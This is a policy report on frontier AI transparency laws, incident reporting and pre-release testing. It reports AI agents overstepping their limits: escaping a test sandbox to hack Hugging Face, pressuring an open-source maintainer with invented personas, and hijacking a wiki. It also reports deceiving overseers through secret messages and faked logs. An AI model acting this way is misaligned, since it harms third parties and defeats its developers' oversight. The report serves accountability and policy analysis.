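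For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice of July 2025 spells out the Act's general duties as two documents. One is a framework much like California's. The other is a model report, which explains what the model can do, how the developer identified and reduced the risks, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer attaches reports from outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the model report must also describe how the developer uses the model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models.

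The developer gives the AI Office the full model report by the time it puts the model on the European market, though the Code sometimes allows a short delay. The report details the company's reasons for releasing the model, but the company can release it without waiting for approval. The public, including researchers, may see only summaries of the report and of the company's safety framework, or nothing, because the Code calls for publishing summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

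The Code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign it must still obey the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to comply with the Act in some other way. A European developer must also do more than follow its own framework, because the Act separately requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the framework is too weak for that purpose, the Commission can object even if the developer has followed it fully.

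### How much the published documents reveal

The broadest measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

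Part of the fall comes from the method. Wan and colleagues changed the questions, added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. But all six companies whose changes they list scored lower than in 2024. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Companies revealed least about their training data, computing, users and effects on the economy. Most published many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so the published results are harder to trust without this information.

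The index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it shows the situation the law was meant to improve. It also scores companies on openness in general and measures little about danger, so IBM's 95 points do not show that IBM manages catastrophic risk better than Anthropic does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. SB 53 does not fill this gap because it defines catastrophic risk by a fixed list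 covering weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, and loss of control.

The other review, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), examines whether readers can tell when a company changes its framework. Zhu compared successive public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn of the change.

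Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, and together they contained 392 material changes. The explanations did not mention 118 of these at all. For another 134 they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. A reader would therefore have missed all or part of the change in

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

of cases. Google DeepMind provides an example. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates", while the announcement reported that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

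Among changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or moved the commitment. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not prove that the frameworks became weaker overall. But companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, and the people who write the explanations may be more interested in what they added.

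These results depend heavily on judgement. No second person coded the documents independently, and Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, including changes to Anthropic's own framework. Different models' classifications mostly matched on whether a commitment had weakened, but matched less often on whether an explanation had fully announced the change. The direction of the changes is therefore better established than the exact share that went unannounced.

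California's duty to justify changes has not yet made an obvious difference. The share of changes that went unannounced was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. xAI published no explanation for the 44 material changes that Zhu counted between its versions of December 2025 and June 2026, though Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law.

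Marked-up copies that show every edit are a simple remedy. Anthropic published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026, which contained 86 material changes. It also keeps a separate compliance framework with a list of changes, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the list against them. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, because a company already knows what it has changed in its own document.

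### A first complaint under the law

A dispute over an OpenAI model shows how hard it can be to enforce a framework that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as the company's first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, according to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

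OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards when a model has high cyber capability, meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model.

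OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks without help. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the framework.

An official deciding the case would have to determine what the framework meant before the release and whether the evidence supported OpenAI's view of the model. OpenAI has an advantage on both points because it wrote the framework and ran the tests. Its explanation may be sincere, but a clarification published with the release is weak evidence of what the company had promised before it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public.

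Still, the complaint would hardly have been possible without public disclosure, which let The Midas Project compare a framework with a system card and identify a specific passage in dispute. Under a confidential scheme, only an official with time to read both documents could have done so.

### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". For example, a developer's framework could cover all ten required topics while treating a model as dangerous only if it can design, build and release a biological weapon with no human help. The same framework could promise one short test before each release, let the chief executive decide whether the result is acceptable, and say the company will consider outside evaluators "where useful".

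The company then trains a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, although the novice still has to do the laboratory work. On the short test, the model does not reach the threshold. The company releases the model and accurately reports the test, the result and the absence of outside evaluators. On a plain reading of the disclosure provisions, the company has complied with SB 53, because it has written, published and followed its framework and has not lied.

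A more careful competitor could be in a worse legal position. If it promises three independent tests and completes only two before a rushed release, it has broken its framework, even though it knows far more about its model than the first company does. As with voluntary pledges, the safest legal advice is to promise less. Soon after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law sets no standards or methods for a framework but holds the company to whatever the company writes.

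Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risks call for verified compliance, but it judges the law by demanding principles that the legislature never adopted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

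Publication puts some pressure on a developer with a weak framework. Researchers can compare the framework with those of competitors, business customers can ask why the developer runs only one test, and legislators can cite it as an example of what the next law should forbid. The working group had roughly this in mind. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California still needs to strengthen its system for independent evaluation. But the pressure works slowly, and the people an attack might harm are often not the company's customers.

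A stricter law would set minimum content for companies' frameworks. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California for something similar in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing. Both requirements would apply regardless of what a company's framework contained.

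Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, because monitoring requires staff and technology that OpenAI already has. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary. California's revenue threshold limits the danger to small rivals for now.

### Who should know what

Kolt and colleagues make the most detailed argument for giving different audiences different information. They expect reporting to make people aware of new risks, push careless developers towards the practices of careful ones, and give governments enough information to design sensible rules. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they also took the companies' worries seriously.

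Under their plan, details of current and planned training runs would go only to governments, since these are the most commercially sensitive. Information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. A report on a dangerous use of a model, for example, could describe what happened without revealing how the company had trained the model. A developer would receive such information only if it contributed its own, which gives developers a reason to take part and prevents free-riding.

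This answers much of the trade-secret objection, because a regulator can learn a secret without competitors learning it. In the United States, SB 53 requires developers to publish information about tests and safeguards, but California officials receive little that the public does not, apart from the internal-use summaries and incident reports. They have no routine access to the planned training runs and technical details that Kolt and colleagues considered most suitable for governments.

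The weak point of confidential reporting is the authority that receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues say it must be able to keep secrets, understand technical evidence, act on what it learns and remain independent. If it cannot keep secrets, its collection of test results on biological weapons becomes a target for people who want to build them. California's emergency office is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes than for assessing AI, though at least one contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined it.

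Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some companies to test less. A company that discovers a dangerous ability has to report it and may later be sued over what it knew, but it can avoid both by never running the test. They suggest legal protection for companies that report honestly, and penalties for those that mislead, deliberately or through negligence. Such protection would help only if the law also required a minimum of testing, because not testing would otherwise still be easier for the company.

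### Can the government make a company speak?

In the United States, disclosure laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts usually allow laws that require a business to state plain facts about its product, such as a food's ingredients. They are more suspicious of laws that require a business to give its opinion on a disputed subject.

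Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show that disclosure rules can fail in court as compelled speech. In September 2024 the court ruled for X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, against a state law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. A month earlier it had ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments would have gone to the state and not to the public, so keeping disclosures confidential does not by itself remove the risk. In December 2025 xAI made both compelled-speech and trade-secret claims when it sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

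SB 53 is probably easier to defend than the social media law because it concerns the safety of a product rather than a company's views on political speech. A model's release date and test scores are facts, but whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a matter of opinion, and experts disagree about it. A duty to publish the results of specified tests would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to publish a written assessment of risk. It would also be harder to satisfy with boilerplate, but it would reveal more to competitors and require the state to decide which tests matter.

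## Incident reporting

An incident report covers something that has already happened, which may be a danger that the developer did not think to test for before release and so left out of its transparency report. In 2026, California was the only US state where a duty to report incidents involving frontier models was in force. Its officials concluded that the duty did not cover the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

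### Incidents, near misses, hazards and flaws

Researchers and governments have not agreed on one definition of an AI incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and adopted a broad definition. It includes events that caused real-world harm, which they call harm events, and events that could have caused harm but did not, which they call near misses.

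A hazard is a condition that makes an incident possible, such as a security flaw in software, even if nothing has happened yet. Suppose a developer tests a model on computers that should have no internet access, but someone has left a connection open. The open connection is a hazard. If the model uses it to enter a hospital's network and a technician cuts the model off in time, the incident is a near miss. If the model deletes patient records before the technician cuts it off, the incident is a harm event.

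Who should hear about a problem depends on what kind of problem it is. Details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, so whoever finds one normally tells only the company that can fix it. A near miss is worth describing to every developer that runs similar tests.

Terms vary between sources. In its public monitor of AI incidents, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. Many of the events Wei and Heim call near misses would be hazards there, so incident counts from different databases are hard to compare.

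### What developers must report, and how fast

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. The text of California's law, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
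3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the reporting deadlines, which differ more than the definitions do.

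| Rules | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities; the office that oversees large developers is in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
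| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death or one seriously damaged building could be enough, even if the damage is far below a billion dollars.

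Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A shorter deadline for disruptions and breaches than for deaths makes sense because a power failure or a cyberattack may still be spreading when the developer learns of it, and a quick report can help others contain it.

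### Two events of July 2026

The Hugging Face incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off their usual safety filters and placed them in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and told law enforcement, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done it.

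The second event took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI too was testing hacking ability with some safeguards off, but it had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and found no resulting real-world harm.

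| Definition | Hugging Face incident | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim's incident | Yes, a harm event | Yes, mainly a near miss |
| Critical safety incident in the state laws | Probably not | No |
| Serious incident that the EU requires a developer to report | Doubtful | Probably not |

The OECD's monitor also classed the first event as an incident, on the grounds that the malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026).

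Under the state laws, the first three kinds of incident require injury or enormous damage, and the break-in caused neither. Whether it counts as the fourth kind is less clear. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the fourth kind into three conditions, all of which an event must meet.

The first is deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had merely used every available means to solve the task. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to the local news site Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they deceived the developer.

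The second condition excludes some tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive the company.

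The remaining condition, a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The incident showed that the models could attack a real company without being instructed to, but the damage was limited and fell far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the METR and Redwood findings came out. A developer must therefore decide whether an event is reportable when even the state may lack the evidence to judge. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that evidence.

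The AISI case more clearly falls outside the law, because Mythos 5 deceived a stranger and the law covers only deception of the model's own developer. The law would not apply at all if Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders cannot confirm how many it used.

The EU's AI Act may not require developers to report incidents that occur before a model's release. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the reporting duty to market access. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was never released. The case for exemption may be weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun giving GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June. The main obstacle to requiring a report on the AISI test is that no serious harm followed.

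### What the injury requirement leaves out

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first definition would require the developer to tell California only if someone died or was injured as a result, which might happen years later and in another country. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million from banks, nobody would be physically hurt and the loss would be under a billion dollars. The developer would then have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the fourth definition describes.

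Reporting an incident takes little work, so the burden on developers doesn't justify a high threshold. A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note of whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty could cover many more events, including any theft of weights or loss of control. They add that if developers report only mass casualties and enormous losses, officials will learn little they don't already know from the news.

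Companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 without clear legal pressure. OpenAI told the public, law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face incident. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. Meta also disclosed an incident.

The companies also decided how much to disclose. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI later released its own technical report, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. No American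 law required OpenAI to report those earlier escapes, which were near misses or worse.

### How reports prevent harm

The most immediate benefit of an incident report is that it warns others. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's own three cases. Anthropic then contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it reached two of the three, and neither had noticed. Anthropic says a later, larger search found four incidents in all, and no others as severe. OpenAI's report therefore led to the discovery of intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

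Comparing reports from different organizations can reveal a common cause of incidents. AISI found that it had misconfigured some tasks so that going beyond the test appeared to be the agent's only way to succeed. Anthropic warned its testing partners that agents try other methods when they can't complete a task as intended. Both now want testers to confirm beforehand that a task has a legitimate solution. Neither could have shown from its own tests that the problem was widespread.

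Reports are more useful for this purpose if they include the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, because readers need both to tell a frequent problem from a rare one. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). These figures need care because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

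Reports can also supply evidence for better rules. After July 2026, legislators who had heard loss of control described as science fiction could point to actual cases. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger SB 53 a month later.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, because someone has to work out what caused each event and compare it with others. The available data is also skewed. Kolt and colleagues noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports by 2024, covered tangible harm from deployed systems but not near misses.

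### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation shows why near misses matter. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning on.

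The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish airlines or pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim call the system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that also has no regulatory power, investigates accidents.

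Cybersecurity relies more on mandatory reporting. A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In 2024 the agency in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, estimated that its draft rules would cover about 316,000 organisations and, over 11 years, produce about 210,000 reports and cost $2.6 billion. The law limits how regulators and courts can use the reports, which are meant to let the agency recognise an attack at one company and warn others before the same attackers reach them.

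Both systems receive far more reports than an AI regulator is likely to get. With 100,000 reports a year, analysts can notice that pilots keep misreading the same chart. A few frontier developers might produce only a handful of critical safety incidents, too few to analyze statistically. An AI authority would therefore have to learn more from each case, which requires detailed reports and skilled investigators. It could also collect reports of near misses, which are more common.

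Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. One pilot among hundreds of thousands can stay anonymous, but readers could probably identify the developer from any detailed account of a frontier model escaping from a test.

### Why incidents go unreported

Some incidents go unreported because the developer does not notice them. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody whose job was to watch the agents had caught it. The obvious remedy is better monitoring, but outsiders can also help by reporting incidents. California's law requires the state to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and Wei and Heim recommend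 separate channels for the different groups that may each know part of what happened. Pesticide monitoring in the United States, for example, draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies.

A company may also notice an incident and not disclose it. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, and Reuters found that its leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it met the standard of "without undue delay". In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A state that has received no reports cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents to report or companies failed to report them.

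*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests rewarding disclosure, for instance by having regulators credit companies for good faith when they report near misses. The public loses little by rewarding a company that would otherwise have stayed silent. Rewards would not reveal incidents that the company never looked for, so Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for assessing risk.

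**Confidentiality.** An incident report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that others could exploit. California exempts the reports from its public records law. Its officials may still send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to secrecy and security. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lets developers submit reports confidentially.

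If reports are kept too secret, other developers cannot learn from them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some states' restrictions on sharing what developers report about internal use, because the federal government is better placed to deal with a threat to national security. Kolt and colleagues' plan to share accident reports among developers would help. Even a short description of the cause would have been enough to prompt a search like Anthropic's.

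From 2027, a developer could have to report the same incident to several authorities by different deadlines. For example, if it discovers at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027 that its model has carried out a cyberattack in which someone was injured, it might have to report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, to the EU's AI Office by Saturday and to California by 16 March. Four sets of officials could then ask overlapping questions while the company's engineers are still repairing the damage.

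California's remedy is to let its emergency office accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this route must declare it, and breaking the federal rules then also violates California's. Illinois has a similar provision. Neither will save any work until a suitable federal scheme exists, and neither affects the European report. A common form would be a simpler improvement, since every authority wants roughly the same information.

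Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting incidents, because a report can give a plaintiff or prosecutor a list of the company's mistakes. The Hugging Face incident has already led to a lawsuit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. A company that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided both, at least for a while. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that voluntary reporting exposes the most open companies to the most scrutiny.

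The European Commission's reporting template deals with this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report. The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), proposes a stronger remedy based on the aviation model, which would separate reporting from liability under the AI Act and create independent bodies to investigate incidents.

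Wei and Heim explain why a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment. People speak more freely to an organisation that can't fine them, but a victim may want that organisation to act. They suggest separate systems for the two goals. Illinois instead sends each report to its attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law. That may help with enforcement, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to argue that a borderline event doesn't have to be reported.

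Legal protection for companies that report incidents should have limits, because a company could otherwise escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it promptly. One compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources. Reports of near misses could receive stronger protection, since near misses leave no victims to compensate.

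### What California will publish

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar yearly report on whistleblower disclosures by employees.

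The first incident report may list few incidents. If the office keeps to the view Snow expressed in August, it will not count the Hugging Face incident, and Mission Local reports that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law. A low total would therefore reflect the definition of an incident more than the safety of frontier models in 2026. The office could reduce confusion by explaining which well-known events it excluded and why. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to secure better information on serious incidents, among other things.

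### Bills that would widen the duty

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. They would have to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious cases.

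Because the bill includes dangerous capabilities, the government could learn of a threat before anyone is harmed. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It could adjust the thresholds as it learned more, without waiting for Congress, but it could also set them so high that the duty covered no more than California's does. Whether a developer would have to report another Hugging Face incident would depend largely on whether the department included unreleased models.

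California may change its own definition sooner. In December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would extend the reporting duty to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). An hour is very little time for people still trying to regain control of a model. To make short deadlines workable, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer first send a bare notice that something has happened, then give a full account once the danger has passed.

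## Safety testing before release

Safety testing is meant to find a model's dangers earlier than incident reports can. Testers give the model set tasks, or attack it, under controlled conditions and record what happens. A capability test measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the model help with requests it should refuse. An alignment test checks whether the model does what its developer intends, even when it could do better at a task by deceiving someone. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a claim that it "passed its safety tests" means little unless the reader knows which tests they were.

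### Who tests, when, and what follows

A testing rule has to settle who runs the tests. For cars, the US government does. Its researchers crash vehicles into walls with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. For AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims rest entirely on tests by the developer or by vendors the developer selects. That overlooks government AI institutes, but most tests are done this way. The developer knows the model best and has access to it first, but also wants to sell it. An institute has nothing to sell and may have secret knowledge about weapons that no company has, but it needs the developer's cooperation. An outside firm can specialise in testing, but the developer usually pays it.

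The rule also has to specify when developers must test. Testing during training can catch a danger before anyone uses the model, even inside the company, but the model will keep changing. If developers test in the last weeks before release, they are testing something close to the finished product but have little time to fix it.

The four main designs differ most in what they require after a bad test result. The developer might have to publish the result, tell an authority, add safeguards or hold the model back.

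| Design | Who tests | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Before release and before most internal use | The developer may not release the model if the risk is "unreasonable" |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | During development, before release and afterwards | Under the Code, the developer may not proceed until the risk is acceptable by its own criteria |
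| UK and US institutes | Government staff, by agreement | Usually shortly before release | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency and other agencies, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | The order gives no power to refuse |

### One test, from task to decision

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1, and their joint report shows how a capability test works. To test hacking, the US institute used 40 public "capture the flag" challenges. In each, the testers hide a secret string of characters behind a deliberate flaw in a program or cipher. They give the model a description, a command line and some software tools, then let it work through many steps on its own. The model solves the challenge if it returns the right string. Nobody has to judge the quality of the answer, so these tests are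 easy to repeat.

o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges (18 of 40), and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent (14 of 40). The score depends on how often the model may try. If it has a chance *p* of solving a challenge in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a challenge 5 percent of the time on a single attempt has about a 40 percent chance of solving it within ten. A real attacker can often try thousands of times, so a test that allows one attempt may badly understate the danger. Forty challenges are also a small sample, so the margin of error on 45 percent is about 15 percentage points either way, which is larger than o1's lead over the earlier model.

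A test score can guide a release decision only if someone compares it with a threshold, and the institutes had none. They reported their findings without judging whether o1 was safe to release. OpenAI's framework at that time rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release if no risk was above medium after safeguards. OpenAI ran its own tests, rated o1 low for cybersecurity and medium overall, and released it. A company with a stricter threshold could have delayed release based on the same results.

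Hacking challenges that require a model to find a hidden string also go out of date. Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access to it in April 2026, would probably solve nearly all of them, so they could no longer be used to distinguish a very dangerous model from a merely capable one. They are also only a rough measure of how much a model helps a person do harm, which is what worries governments.

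The novice experiments that developers use for biological weapons, known as uplift studies, measure that help directly. Suppose 60 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with a model and 60 attempt it without. If 24 of the first group succeed and 12 of the second, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 16 points, so the true figure could be anything from slight to very large. A larger study would narrow the range but take longer and cost more. Methods are still unsettled. The US institute asked for comments on draft guidance only on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will accept them until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

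### SB 1047 and unreasonable risk

California nearly made test results a legal condition for release. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. The bill addressed "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar harm from a model acting with little human oversight; and other comparably serious harms.

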